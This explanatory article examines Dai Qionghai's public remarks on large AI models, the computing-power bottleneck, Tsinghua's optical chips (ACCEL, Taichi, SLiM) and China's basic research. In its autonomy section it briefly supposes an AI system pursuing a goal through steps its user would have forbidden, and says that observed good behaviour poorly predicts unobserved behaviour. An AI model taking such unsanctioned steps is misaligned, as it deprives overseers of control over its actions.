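# Dai Qionghai on large AI models and China's AI priorities

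## Who Dai Qionghai is and how he judges large models

Dai Qionghai is a Chinese engineer who designs cameras and microscopes that rely on computation. He is a professor of automation at Tsinghua University in Beijing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and the chairman of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI), the national learned society for the field. Since the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, newspapers have quoted Dai on large models, the kind of AI behind the chatbot. He thinks large models are a real advance but that a shortage of computing power is holding them back. He also thinks that China is better at applying AI than at the basic technology, and that the next algorithms will come from the study of the brain.

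### Research and posts

Dai directs the Beijing National Research Center for Information Science and Technology and is dean of Tsinghua's School of Information Science and Technology. The center's newsletter, 北京信息科学与技术国家研究中心's *简报* (2026), gives a fair sample of its research. It includes a review of computational imaging in astronomy, in which engineers design optics and algorithms together so that software can recover detail otherwise lost to blur, air turbulence or detector noise. It also describes a method for tracking several animals at once in a video, which learns from raw footage without labelled examples. A third project, on which Dai is a corresponding author, recorded electrical signals and the activity of about ten thousand single neurons across the cortex of anaesthetised mice. Some neurons were more active when the overall electrical signal went quiet. None of these projects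 involves training a large language model. Dai's background is in optics, machine vision and neuroscience, which helps to explain what he emphasises when he discusses large models.

Dai already chaired CAAI when its congress met in Chengdu in October 2021, according to Sichuan University's *Chinese Congress on Artificial Intelligence Convened in Chengdu* (2021). CAAI (中国人工智能学会) still listed him as chairman in *ACAIT2026丨第十届亚洲人工智能技术大会征稿通知*, its call for papers for a conference in Chongqing in autumn 2026. He also edits the *Journal of Intelligent Systems*, according to Harbin Engineering University's *Leading Experts Collaborate to Elevate the Journal of Intelligent Systems* (2025).

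The chairmanship of CAAI does not appear to carry regulatory power. The association dates from 1981 and is authorised by the Ministry of Civil Affairs. One of its branches, the Extenics Society (2021), lists its activities: conferences, journals, science education, prizes, consultation and the assessment of technology. The list includes no power to license a model, fine a company or write binding rules. *Chinese Association for AI* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, gives the association's purpose as supporting research.

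CAAI has access to people in power. It can recommend candidates for China's two national academies, and it runs events with public bodies. At one of these, a December 2023 summit that CAAI hosted with a research center and the Dongguan city government, 40 experts agreed on a joint statement. The China Association for Science and Technology announced the statement in *Consensus for CICAS2023 (Dongguan) was released* (2024). Dai also has his own access to government. Tianjin University describes him as a Counsellor of the State Council, an advisory post under China's cabinet. Officials may well listen to him, but they don't have to follow his advice.

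### What a large model is

A large model is a neural network with billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. *人工智能大模型* (2023), an essay in a Hong Kong journal, treats the Chinese term as equivalent to the English "foundation model", but adds that writers disagree about the definition. The term covers models that handle images as well as text-only models.

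The change from earlier AI lies mainly in the training. In the lecture slides of 纪 (2026), in *人工智能前沿进展与大模型时代的人才培养*, the older kind of system is a small model that learns one task from examples that people have labelled. Such a model can give the English word for "computer" if someone trained it to translate, and has no answer to 1 + 2. A large model learns from unlabelled books, news and papers, and the text itself supplies the right answers. A language model reads the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the parameters to lower the sum

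L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gave a high probability to the tokens that really came next. Whatever the model picks up about grammar, medicine or arithmetic along the way ends up in the parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion of them in 2020. The Chinese model Kimi K3, which anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion, as Chen and Gu (2026), in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, report.

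### The record of Dai's remarks

Most of what Dai has said about large models is available only as a few sentences in the press. The main reports are two from China Daily, *China accelerating development of large language models* (2023) and *Experts sharpen focus on new frontiers of AI* (2025), and one from the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报 (Wenhui Daily), *算法创新算力突围孕育新范式* (2023).

| Date | Occasion | What survives |
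|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2023 (publication) | Not stated; the article opens with the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing | One direct quotation and a sentence of paraphrase in China Daily |
| 7 July 2023 | World AI Conference, Shanghai, at a session on the opportunities and risks of general-purpose AI | Paraphrase and one direct quotation, on the energy use of chips, in 文汇报 |
| 6 July 2025 | Keynote at the annual meeting of the China Association for Science and Technology, Beijing | Three direct quotations, otherwise paraphrase, in China Daily |
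| 18 May 2026 | Conference session at Tsinghua on basic research in the age of AI | The title of Dai's keynote, "AI empowering basic research", in the newsletter of the 北京信息科学与技术国家研究中心 |

In the 2023 China Daily quotation, Dai discusses China's weakness in basic technology and talent and hardly mentions the models themselves. The evidence for his judgement of them comes from the Shanghai session and the 2025 keynote. The most contentious sentence, on whether models can decide anything for themselves, is a reporter's English paraphrase, from an article whose print version, *Experts sharpen focus on new frontiers of AI*, is by Li (2025). Dai's own wording may have been narrower.

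### Emergence and chains of thought

In Shanghai, Dai named computing power as the biggest bottleneck for AI, but he spoke favorably of what large models could already do, saying they showed an "emergence" of knowledge and ability. 文汇报, rather than Dai, explains emergence as the appearance of new abilities once a group reaches a certain size, and remarks that large models can do almost anything. In AI, the word means that larger models have abilities that smaller ones lack.

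An ability can seem to arrive suddenly even when nothing inside the model has changed abruptly. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. As p rises from 0.7 to 0.9 to 0.99, the model's chance of solving the whole problem, p¹⁰, rises from about 3% to 35% to 90%. Researchers do find steady improvement in language models, whose error in predicting text falls along a predictable curve as developers add parameters and data. Dai's word describes the observation well enough, but it doesn't explain how abilities appear or help predict which one will come next.

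Dai tied these abilities to the chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. In his view, such chains let data and logical knowledge drive the model together, which makes it useful for understanding and producing content and for solving scientific problems. If asked for the price of three notebooks at 4 yuan each and a pen at 5, for example, the model may first write "3 × 4 = 12". It then predicts the next tokens from text that includes this line, so only one easy addition remains. But the model still predicts every step, and nothing in the procedure rules out an invalid one. The term "logical knowledge" is therefore too generous if logic means rules that the system cannot break.

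The part about science has held up. In October 2026 the software scientist He Jifeng, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that AI can do more and more of what only professional researchers could do before (羊城派, *何积丰院士谈AI时代人才的三种能力*, 2026).

### The claim that models cannot decide for themselves

By July 2025 Dai was putting more weight on AI's limits. Dai began the keynote by describing how quickly people had adopted AI. ChatGPT had gained 100 million monthly users in two months, and the Chinese model DeepSeek had gained 100 million users in two weeks. Dai then dismissed worries that AI would replace people at their tasks. China Daily paraphrased Dai as saying that current language models "cannot autonomously make decisions, but rely heavily on human input". Dai also showed a video of a humanoid robot that could turn a somersault but failed to put objects on a table when something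 was in the way.

The argument has a stated premise, that models do not decide for themselves, and an unstated one, that a system must decide for itself before it can replace anybody.

"Human input" can mean several things. Language models depend on it heavily in the sense that people wrote most of the text they learn from. But pre-training doesn't use labelling by hand, and neither does the animal-tracking method from Dai's own group. A chatbot also needs a person's request before it does anything useful. None of this settles how autonomous a system is, which depends on how much it does between the request and the result. It helps to consider choosing a goal, planning the steps and acting without supervision separately, because a system can do one of these and not another.

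Dai's position is strong on goals, since a company or a user decides what a system is for. He Jifeng argued much the same more than a year later, saying that the depth and quality of everything AI produces depend on the depth of human understanding, and that people need to be able to define problems, verify results and make moral judgements. But the goals people assign are rarely complete. Someone who asks for a better battery material leaves open which property to measure first and which candidates to drop. A system that settles these points is making decisions in the ordinary sense of the word, even though it did not choose the purpose.

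The claim is much weaker on planning. *大模型及其发展趋势*, an undated document from Dai's own university, Tsinghua, describes models as turning into agents, systems that plan tasks, write code and use other software to reach a goal. In March 2026 Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, told a forum in Beijing that AI was moving from answering exam questions to getting things done, according to the summary in 中国发展研究基金会's *人工智能产业化应用专题研讨会* (2026). Four months later 科技导报's *倒计时30天！15位院士任会议主席！2026科学智能大会前瞻* (2026) described research agents as completing a full cycle of work, from reading the literature and planning experiments to adjusting the parameters and analysing the results. The article is a conference advertisement and names no system, but it describes exactly the kind of planning that Dai's sentence, taken literally, rules out.

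An agent can work with or without human supervision. The model receives the goal and a record of what has happened so far, then proposes an action, such as a search or a piece of code to run. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the outcome to the record, and the model proposes the next one. A developer can make this loop wait for a person's approval at every pass, only at the end, or never.

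Some developers already let models make some decisions. In an October 2026 interview, Deng Zhonghan, a chip designer and fellow member of Dai's academy, said his group had run DeepSeek on a single chip and used such models to analyse video and respond to what they found, including by raising alarms and making decisions (张, 2026, *中国工程院院士邓中翰：将CPU所承载的规则约束嵌入大模型底层，可减少AI幻觉*).

The claim is wrong as a general statement about AI in 2026. At best, it means that people still set the final goals and answer for the results, which is defensible. But this is less reassuring than it sounds, because a system can pursue a person's goal through steps that person would have forbidden.

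### What this leaves out about jobs

Even on the best reading, Dai's argument doesn't support his conclusion about replacement, because a machine can take over work without choosing any goals. Ten clerks might each spend 60% of their hours drafting letters. If a model writes the drafts and checking them takes 10% of each clerk's hours, the old workload fits into half the time. Five clerks can then do the work of ten, with people still deciding what the letters are for. Whether the other five keep their jobs depends on how much more work the employer finds for them, not on the model's autonomy.

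Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua and a Turing Award winner, came closer to this point at the 2023 conference in Shanghai. In 文汇报, he says that language models have made much paperwork easier and that people can try giving more of their work to machines. Dai may have meant only that whole occupations will not vanish, which is a weaker and more plausible claim. But the keynote report uses the phrase "human tasks", and such systems take over tasks before whole occupations.

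### Opacity, and the thin record on safety

Dai also told the 2025 meeting that the inner workings of deep learning models are hard to explain because the models are complex and nonlinear. He is right, as a network with two layers, W₁ and W₂, shows. If both layers are linear, the output is W₂W₁x, so they combine into a single table of weights and a given change in the input always has the same effect. Practical networks put a nonlinear function σ between the layers, so the output is W₂σ(W₁x). With a common choice of σ, each unit in the middle switches on or off depending on the input, and n units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. The effect of one input then depends on which units are on, and a large model stacks many such layers.

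In the reports, Dai does not say what this means for safety. Deng said in the October 2026 interview that the unexplainable workings of language models, together with their tendency to state falsehoods, could become a major risk as AI develops. He proposed building human rules and constraints into the computation underneath the model, which would address the invalid steps that a chain of thought lets through. Deng leads a project that makes chips for this purpose, so he has an interest in this remedy. But his worry bears on Dai's keynote. If nobody can explain how a model arrives at its output, the assurance that it only follows human input has to come from observing its behaviour, and good behaviour in observed cases is a limited guide to how it will behave in others.

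These reports attribute no proposal to Dai on ethics, safety or governance more broadly. The Shanghai session had "risks" in its title, but the risk the newspaper discusses is AI's electricity consumption. At the 2025 meeting, the cryptographer Wang Xiaoyun, not Dai, talked about privacy and deepfakes. In May 2026 Dai co-hosted an online lecture on emotional AI that ended with a call for "ethical alignment", but the phrase was the lecturer Ren Fuji's. The Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance* describes a forum co-hosted by CAAI's AI Ethics Committee, but it doesn't record Dai's own opinion on these questions either.

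## Computing power as the bottleneck, and light-based chips as the answer

At the Shanghai session in July 2023, Dai said that over the previous five years computing power had gone from supporting AI to holding it back. Dai instead wanted hardware that does much of its arithmetic with light. Dai's own laboratory develops such chips.

### The doubling-rate argument

According to 文汇报, the computing power of chips doubles every 18 months, while the computation needed to train increasingly complex networks doubles every three or four months. Chips improving at this pace fall further behind each year, which is the argument for new hardware. The reporter cites no source for these rates but gives them directly before a remark by Dai, so they may come from Dai's talk.

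A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(60/d) in five years. That factor is about 10 for a doubling time of 18 months, about 33,000 for four months, and about a million for three months. To keep up with demand, a developer would need at least 3,000 times as many chips after five years as at the start.

Both rates look too pessimistic. An optics paper, *Inverse-designed gyrotropic scatterers for non-reciprocal analog computing*, puts the average computation behind machine-learning systems at 10¹⁶ operations in 2011 and 10²⁴ in 2022. That is a doubling about every five months, or a 4,000-fold rise over five years. AI chips have also improved faster than the 18-month rule predicts. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Development of High-Density Computing Power in China*, give 19 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's P100 (2016) and nearly 20,000 trillion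 for the B100 (2024). That is a doubling about every ten months, partly because newer chips calculate with shorter, less precise numbers. At that rate, chips improve about 75-fold over five years, while demand grows more than 50 times as much.

But developers choose how much to spend on training, and they find ways to do more with less computing power. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. Dai was right that computing power is scarce, but that doesn't mean light-based chips have to replace electronic ones, because developers can also buy more electronic chips and connect them.

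The most dramatic estimate of China's shortage in the same article comes from Wang Yu, the head of Tsinghua's electronic engineering department, who reckoned that if all 1.4 billion people in China used large models, the country would need at least a thousand times the computing power it had. The estimate depends heavily on how often people would use the models, which the article leaves open.

文汇报 also mentions a forecast, without naming its source, that AI computing will use 500 billion kWh of electricity a year by 2030, or 5% of world generation. The percentage is wrong, because the world generates roughly 30,000 billion kWh a year and 500 billion is under 2% of that. It is about 5% of China's generation, based on the 2024 figures in Wang and colleagues, so somebody may have confused the national total with the global one. The 500 billion figure is plausible. The International Energy Agency,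 whose projection Wang and colleagues cite, expects data centres to use 945 billion kWh in 2030, though that includes a lot of computing besides AI.

### How light multiplies

Optoelectronic computing targets one operation, the multiplication of a matrix by a vector, because neural networks spend most of their arithmetic on it. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs:

yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ

An electronic chip computes the products and sums with transistors, which use energy whenever they switch. In one kind of optical chip, the brightness of a light beam represents the input xⱼ. The beam is multiplied by wᵢⱼ when it passes through an element that transmits that fraction of the light, and a detector adds the beams that belong to output i by collecting them together. If beams of brightness 2 and 3 pass through elements that transmit 0.5 and 0.2 of the light, the detector receives 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6.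 Other designs use diffraction, or interference between beams.

Light-based chips avoid the delay that resistance and capacitance cause in long, densely packed wires. Several wavelengths can also share a waveguide and carry separate calculations at once. These advantages don't come from light's speed, since light in a silicon waveguide moves at 30–50% of its speed in a vacuum, about as fast as a signal in a good electrical line, as Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026) explain in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*.

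The energy saving grows with the size of the matrix. Multiplying by an n × n matrix takes n² multiplications but involves only n inputs and n outputs, and an optical chip spends most of its energy converting those inputs and outputs. With n = 32, the chip converts 64 numbers and performs 1,024 multiplications, or 16 per conversion. With n = 1,024, it performs 512 per conversion.

### Where the savings go

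Models keep their parameters in digital memory, so a chip has to turn digital numbers into electrical signals and then into light, and afterwards turn the result back. Zhu and colleagues model the power that a converter uses as

P = F · 2ᵇ · f,

where b is the number of bits, f is the conversion rate and F depends on the converter. Going from 4 bits to 8 multiplies the power by 16. Higher precision also calls for a stronger laser, as does any light that the chip loses along the way.

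The conversions repeat at every layer because of the nonlinear steps between matrix multiplications. According to Zhou and Dong (2026) in *Prospects of photonic computing for artificial intelligence*, there is no mature way to do these steps with light, so most systems convert the signal back to electronic form each time. Many chips also use heat to maintain their weights, which takes power even when the chip is idle.

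Language models pose another problem because their attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others, multiplies two matrices that both change with the input. Many diffractive chips are poorly suited to this because their weights are permanently fixed during manufacturing, as Ning, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence*. A reprogrammable chip can do this multiplication, but it may have to convert n² new weights as well as the inputs, which would eliminate much of the saving.

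Memory may be the largest obstacle. Ning and colleagues report that Llama 2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, produces about 32 tokens per second on Nvidia's A100 chip. A model does about two operations per parameter for each token, which makes 0.45 trillion operations per second. Nvidia rates the A100 at 156 trillion or more, depending on the precision. Over 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused, mainly because the parameters don't arrive from memory quickly enough. Operators can keep the chip busier by serving many users at once, but a faster multiplier alone would do little to speed up this model.

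Engineers generally train optical networks on GPUs, the electronic processors that also run most other AI, and then copy the finished weights to the optical chip, according to 潘, 李 and 仇 (2025) in *大规模智能光子计算推理的突破性进展*. Small manufacturing errors make the real chip behave differently from the simulated one. In 2024, Dai and Fang Lu, an electronic engineer at Tsinghua, worked on this problem with a method that uses light to train the network on the physical system itself. Zhang describes the resulting chip, Taichi-II, in *Chinese team creates world's first AI training system*. Training a large model on an optical chip is still a long way off.

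### The millionfold forecast

Dai told the Shanghai session that optoelectronic computing, once in use, could make computing thousands of times faster and a million times more energy-efficient. For example, he said the total computing energy of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, would fall from a tonne of coal to a gram.

A tonne is a million grams, so the example repeats the efficiency claim and applies it to the whole program. Suppose that a fraction q of a program's energy goes into operations that light can take over, and that light does them s times more efficiently. The program as a whole then improves by a factor of

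1 / (1 − q + q/s).

If q is 0.9, the total saving is only about tenfold, even when s is a million. A millionfold saving would require practically all the energy to go into those operations. AlphaGo also uses ordinary processors to search through possible sequences of moves, and computing with light doesn't reduce the energy used for that search, so the coal comparison is not a credible forecast for AlphaGo, let alone for a large model.

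The numbers probably come from ACCEL, an image-recognition chip that Dai, Fang and their colleagues published later in 2023. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Chinese scientists develop super-efficient all-analog photoelectronic chip* (2023) repeats the main result, that ACCEL runs at over 3,000 times the speed of a leading GPU and uses 4 million times less energy. Light from an image passes through etched plates, and its diffraction performs most of the arithmetic. A grid of 32 × 32 detectors turns the light into currents, and a small analog circuit combines these into an answer. The chip needs no analog-to-digital converter, which removes one of the largest sources of delay and energy use.

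The measurement was real but covered a narrow task, in which ACCEL sorted pictures into three classes (horses, ambulances and wardrobes) and got 82% right. It took 72 nanoseconds and 4.4 nanojoules per image, against 0.26 milliseconds and 18.5 millijoules for an A100 GPU at the same accuracy. The GPU had to process the images one at a time, which is realistic for a camera in a moving car but leaves most of the GPU idle. ACCEL's efficiency also depends on how operations are counted. The team put it at 74,800 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS/W), but at only 4,950 when it counted the operations a conventional network would need for the same accuracy.

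Dai's expertise makes the forecast worth taking seriously, but he also has a professional interest, and perhaps a financial one, in people believing it. His laboratory's page on optoelectronic computing, *光电计算*, credits ACCEL and its successor Taichi with a thousandfold gain in computing power and a millionfold gain in efficiency, and lists more than 50 patents.

### From ACCEL to a small language model

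The later chips handle harder tasks. Taichi, from April 2024, spreads a task across many shallow optical networks rather than one deep one. It divides the problem using a binary code, in which eleven yes-or-no answers, for instance, are enough to tell 1,623 characters apart, since 2¹¹ = 2,048. Tsinghua University's *Large-scale photonic chiplet Taichi empowers 160-TOPS/W artificial general intelligence* (2024) gives an efficiency of 160 TOPS/W for the chip alone, less than 1/400 of ACCEL's headline figure. The page also lists billions of neurons for Taichi, while the abstract of the paper in *Science* lists millions.

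Users can change the weights in Dai and Fang's diffractive tensorized unit (DTU). Its core handles 32 × 32 matrices and builds larger ones in pieces. On a word-prediction task, the chip reached 58.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% in simulation, according to a summary by Lightelligence, which makes optical chips (*Diffractive tensorized unit for million-TOPS general-purpose computing*, 2026).

SLiM, a chip from Fang's group, is the closest the Tsinghua work has come to a large model. *Hundred-layer photonic deep learning*, by Zhou, Jiang and Xu, reports that errors in analog hardware build up from layer to layer and had limited optical networks to about ten layers. SLiM sends light through a single optical layer, detects it, and starts the next layer from the detected signal, which stops the errors from accumulating. Tsinghua University's *Progress in Photonic Deep Learning Made by Lu Fang's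 Research Group* (2026) reports a 100-layer network for images and language-model-style networks that generate text and pictures. The announcement credits Fang and does not mention Dai.

| Chip | Task | Size | Accuracy | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCEL (2023) | Photographs, 3 classes | Two optical layers, one electronic | 82.0% | 74,800 TOPS/W, whole system |
| Taichi (2024) | Characters, 1,623 classes; photographs, 100 classes | 64 × 64 inputs and outputs | 91.89%; 87.74% | 160 TOPS/W, chip only |
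| DTU (summary from 2026) | Handwritten digits; word prediction | 32 × 32 core | 97.7%; 58.6% | No measured figure in the summary |
| SLiM (announced May 2026) | Photographs, 1,000 classes; text | 100 layers; 0.345 billion parameters in 384 layers | 85.2%; text close to simulation | No figure in the announcement or abstract |

Tsinghua calls the SLiM networks "photonic large models", but 0.345 billion parameters is small for a language model. GPT-3 had about 500 times as many, and Kimi K3 has about 8,000 times as many. None of these chips has run a model with billions of parameters. SLiM is still an advance, because it shows that an optical chip can carry out the operations of a language model through hundreds of layers. A drawback of its method is that every detection turns light back into an electrical signal. Without an energy figure for the whole system, including memory, these results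 don't show whether SLiM saves energy compared with a GPU.

Other groups have made progress. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published work on an all-optical chip for generative models in December 2025 (TrendForce, *Chinese Scientists Achieved New Breakthrough in Next-Gen Optical Computing Chips*, 2025). But much of the hardware is still small. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a processor built in Heidelberg with nine inputs and three outputs.

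In a 2022 review, *Analog Optical Computing for Artificial Intelligence*, Wu, Lin and colleagues, including Dai, expected large optical processors to reach practical use soon, in combination with electronics. Sun, Yang and colleagues, including ACCEL's first author, Chen Yitong, are more cautious in *Photonic computing chips under the speed-complexity trade-off* (2026). They write that the advantages of such chips are "still difficult to fully realize in complex intelligent tasks".

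### China's chip shortage in 2026

Computing power is still scarce in China. In July 2026 Dong Longfei, a senior vice-president of the chipmaker Moore Threads, said that demand exceeded supply (Yang, 2026, *WAIC 2026"超节点"密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*). The investor Zhou Zhifeng told Yang that servers that used to cost 3 million yuan now sold for more than 10 million. Both men have a stake in the chip business, but a threefold price rise is hard to explain without a shortage. Zhou added that running models now takes more computing power than training them. The 2023 argument was about training, whereas running a model is often slowed by memory.

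American export controls are part of the reason. In the Guancha.cn interview *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Fudan University political scientist Cai Cuihong traces how they grew. The United States restricted advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment in 2022 and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, in 2024. China also has trouble making substitutes. Wang and colleagues describe difficulties with the most advanced chips, at 7 nanometres and below, and a large gap in high-bandwidth memory. Cai points out that the controls have not stopped Chinese models from approaching the frontier, although Kimi K3's developers concede that it trails the best American systems.

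China's main response has been to connect more electronic chips. Huawei linked 384 of its Ascend processors into one machine in 2025, and in July 2026 it exhibited a successor with 1,024. The new machine performs 10¹⁸ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Another company, Sugon, showed a cluster of 100,000 domestic processors. Such machines use a lot of electricity, and they need careful maintenance because one faulty chip can halt a machine worth over 100 million yuan.

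Software is another weakness. Most developers write for Nvidia's CUDA and PyTorch, both American, while Chinese chipmakers each have their own tools. Gao Linli of Moore Threads told Yang that the industry wants developers to be able to write code once and run it on any Chinese chip. A new optical processor would also need software support.

These electronic machines also give a more realistic benchmark for optical chips than ACCEL's comparison does. If Huawei's new machine draws 400 kW, Dong's figure for a large system of this type, it delivers about 2.5 TOPS/W. Ning and colleagues project that a scaled-up version of their optical chip would deliver 4.6 TOPS/W when both matrices keep changing and 9.5 when the weights are fixed. That would make it about two to four times as efficient as Huawei's machine, which is valuable but far less than a million times. These figures are also projections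 from a prototype that the team ran at only 12,500 steps per second.

These machines already use light for wiring. Electrical signals in copper fade badly within three metres, while light can carry data for hundreds of metres. The chipmaker Biren has presented an optical design that connects up to 1,024 processors. Wang and colleagues also expect optical links to spread, but they do not propose computing with light as a remedy for China's shortage.

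## Basic research, talent and AI for Science

Dai saw weaknesses in Chinese AI beyond chips. In June 2023 China Daily quoted him as saying that China had become "the world's largest AI application market" but "still lags behind in basic technology and talents". He wanted the country to train more AI specialists, do more basic research and strengthen its original innovation. Two weeks earlier, in *China making headway in large-scale AI models*, Cheng (2023) had paraphrased him making a similar comparison between China and the United States. Dai doesn't say in either article how he measured the market, so "largest" could refer to users, spending or the number of products.

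The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a government body, had just counted at least 79 Chinese models with over a billion parameters each. Its head, Zhao Zhiyun, told Cheng that China and the United States together had produced 80% of the world's large models. But Zhao also said that universities and research institutes were cooperating less with companies. That supports Dai's worry, because universities do much of the basic research while companies own most of the computing power needed to test it on large models.

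### What Sun Maosong and Kai-Fu Lee said

Sun Maosong, who helps run Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made a stronger claim a month later. Jin (2023) reports in *Basic Scientific Breakthroughs Are Key to LLM Development, AI Expert Says* that Sun thought China had narrowed the gap that ChatGPT opened, but without any qualitative change. He saw basic science as the way to catch up, because nobody yet knew how ChatGPT worked. Once researchers understood how it worked, he thought, they could overcome the limits of existing models and build the theory of the next generation.

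This argument has weakened over the past three years, as models have become far more capable while their inner workings remain largely unexplained. Developers evidently didn't need the theory to make models more capable, though they may still need it to make them reliable. Dai's version of the argument is harder to test because he never says in these reports what "basic technology" includes.

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who used to run Google in China, was more worried about reliance on open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies start from one and train it further for their own purposes. Lee told Cheng that Chinese companies should not depend on this too much. Open models performed worse than the ones foreign companies kept to themselves, so they would become a "ceiling" for anyone who built on them. Foreign developers might also stop releasing them. That would only cut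 companies off from new versions, because they could keep using the models they had already downloaded.

### Original and independent innovation

Lee's advice was mainly about dependence. Chinese science policy uses the term "independent innovation" for developing key technology at home so that foreign suppliers cannot cut it off. Dai's advice was about originality, and the policy term for that is "original innovation", which means creating new principles or methods instead of improving borrowed ones.

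*简报 2026年4月刊* (2026), the newsletter of the Beijing National Research Center for Information Science and Technology, which Dai directs, reports that a Tsinghua team released a trial version of GME, software that design programs use to represent solid shapes. Sun Jiaguang, a senior member of the project, wants it to replace foreign software with a Chinese equivalent, and a ship-design program based on it has already gone out to more than 2,500 users. GME is close to a domestic copy of a foreign product, which is independent without being original. Even if it did nothing new, it would make China safer by reducing its reliance on foreign software.

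Dai's own work is the opposite case, original but not independent. His group has built a new method for cleaning up telescope images, but the method relies on pictures from the James Webb Space Telescope, which NASA runs with European and Canadian partners.

If replacing foreign products and discovering new principles compete for the same money, replacement will usually look like the safer choice. It has a known end point and an official can check whether it succeeded, whereas nobody can promise a new principle by a certain date.

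Dai tends to ask for both together. On 3 April 2026 he urged young researchers at his center to lead with original work and innovate independently, so that breakthroughs in key technologies would make China self-reliant in information technology. Xi Jinping made a similar call at the end of that month, for stronger basic research and a greater capacity for original innovation, according to *Xi: Strengthen basic research* (Cao, 2026). The government evidently did not think the gap Dai described in 2023 had closed.

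### "Vertical development"

A remark in Dai's July 2025 keynote seems at odds with the 2023 diagnosis and the 2026 talk. As China Daily paraphrased it, AI was moving "from horizontal to vertical development", with a focus on "advancing more mature technologies" to make China more competitive.

In the technology business, a "vertical" product serves a single sector, such as medicine or electricity, while a "horizontal" one serves everybody. Sun Maosong used "vertical" in this sense in 2023, when he advised Chinese developers to concentrate on vertical applications. If Dai meant the same, he was recommending that China do more of what he thought it already did well.

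"More mature technologies" is also ambiguous. It could mean backing technologies that are already mature, which would conflict with the call for original work, because new principles start out immature. It could equally mean developing technologies until they mature. The rest of the keynote fits the second reading better, since Dai complained about the limits of computer vision and wanted better microscopes for studying the brain, and neither is a plan for selling finished products. Both phrases come from a reporter's English summary of a Chinese speech, so they are weak evidence of a change of mind.

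The advice Dai gave the young researchers in April 2026 contains a more serious tension. He told them to cross the boundaries between disciplines, not to work for papers alone, and to put their results into use. He said research should "reach the sky and stand on the ground", a Chinese saying that here means working on both frontier questions and practical needs. His advice about papers is sensible, although the center's newsletters still feature papers in *Nature* and *Science* most prominently. Urging researchers to put their results into use is riskier, because some of the best basic research has no use for a long time.

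The career of Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, shows how long that can be. Zhou told 甘晓 (2026), in *为人工智能打造应对现实世界复杂变化的理论方法体系*, that machine learning was so unfashionable in the 1990s that people called AI a fraud. Without steady grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, Zhou might have had to switch to a more popular subject. Around 2012, Zhou's group began to study what happens when the world changes after a model is trained, for example when a pollution monitor is exposed to a source of pollution that was not in its training data.

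One of its results concerns dynamic regret, the difference between a learner's total error and that of an ideal rival who makes the best choice at every moment:

R(T) = Σₜ fₜ(xₜ) − Σₜ fₜ(uₜ)

Here fₜ measures the error at time t, xₜ is the learner's choice and uₜ is the rival's. The learner's average gap behind the rival shrinks towards zero if R(T) grows more slowly than T, but stays the same if R(T) grows in proportion to T. Zhou's group found a method that achieves the slower growth as long as the world doesn't change too fast. This is basic research in Dai's sense, and a rule requiring early applications could easily have ended it.

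Dai seems to know this. According to the *简报 2026年1-2月刊* (2026), he told the center's staff in January 2026 that research needs lasting patience. But he doesn't explain how a young researcher should choose when patience and usefulness conflict.

### Chinese models since 2023

The gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed greatly. Chen and Gu describe Kimi K3 as the largest open model in the world by number of parameters. Size alone is weak evidence of ability, but the strongest open models are now Chinese, and they trail the best American models by months. Lee's warning is therefore partly out of date, since Chinese companies now train and release their own models instead of waiting for foreign ones to adapt. Lee was right, though, that open models would stay behind the ones companies keep private.

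This is clear progress in independence. Originality is harder to judge, because most of the ideas behind these models came from outside China. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design that nearly all language models use, in 2017, and OpenAI showed how much scaling improved it. Chinese developers have since made real contributions. DeepSeek, for instance, devised a form of attention that uses less memory by keeping a compressed record of earlier tokens. The method is new, but it improves a borrowed design, so it would not count as original innovation under the strict definition, which excludes improvements.

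The strict definition is probably too strict. American laboratories also rely mostly on improvements to the transformer, and a long series of improvements can matter more than one new principle. On a fair comparison, Dai's remark about basic technology was accurate in 2023 and is now about half right. China has not yet produced an idea as influential as the transformer, but its companies do much more than apply other people's inventions.

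China does even better on broader measures of science. Sarkar (2026) notes in *AI dominates the 4th International Congress of Basic Science in Beijing* that *Nature*'s 2026 Research Leaders ranking put China first, ahead of the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. But the ranking covers science as a whole and is based on papers, the measure Dai told young researchers not to rely on. In September 2025, Yang Shanlin, another member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, described China's problems in basic research alongside its strengths in technology in China Daily's *Cultivate talent for new progress in AI technology* (2025).

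### Talent

A country can lack talent because it trains too few people, because the people it trains leave, or because they have the wrong mix of skills. Dai didn't distinguish between these causes in his 2023 remark, though they require different policies.

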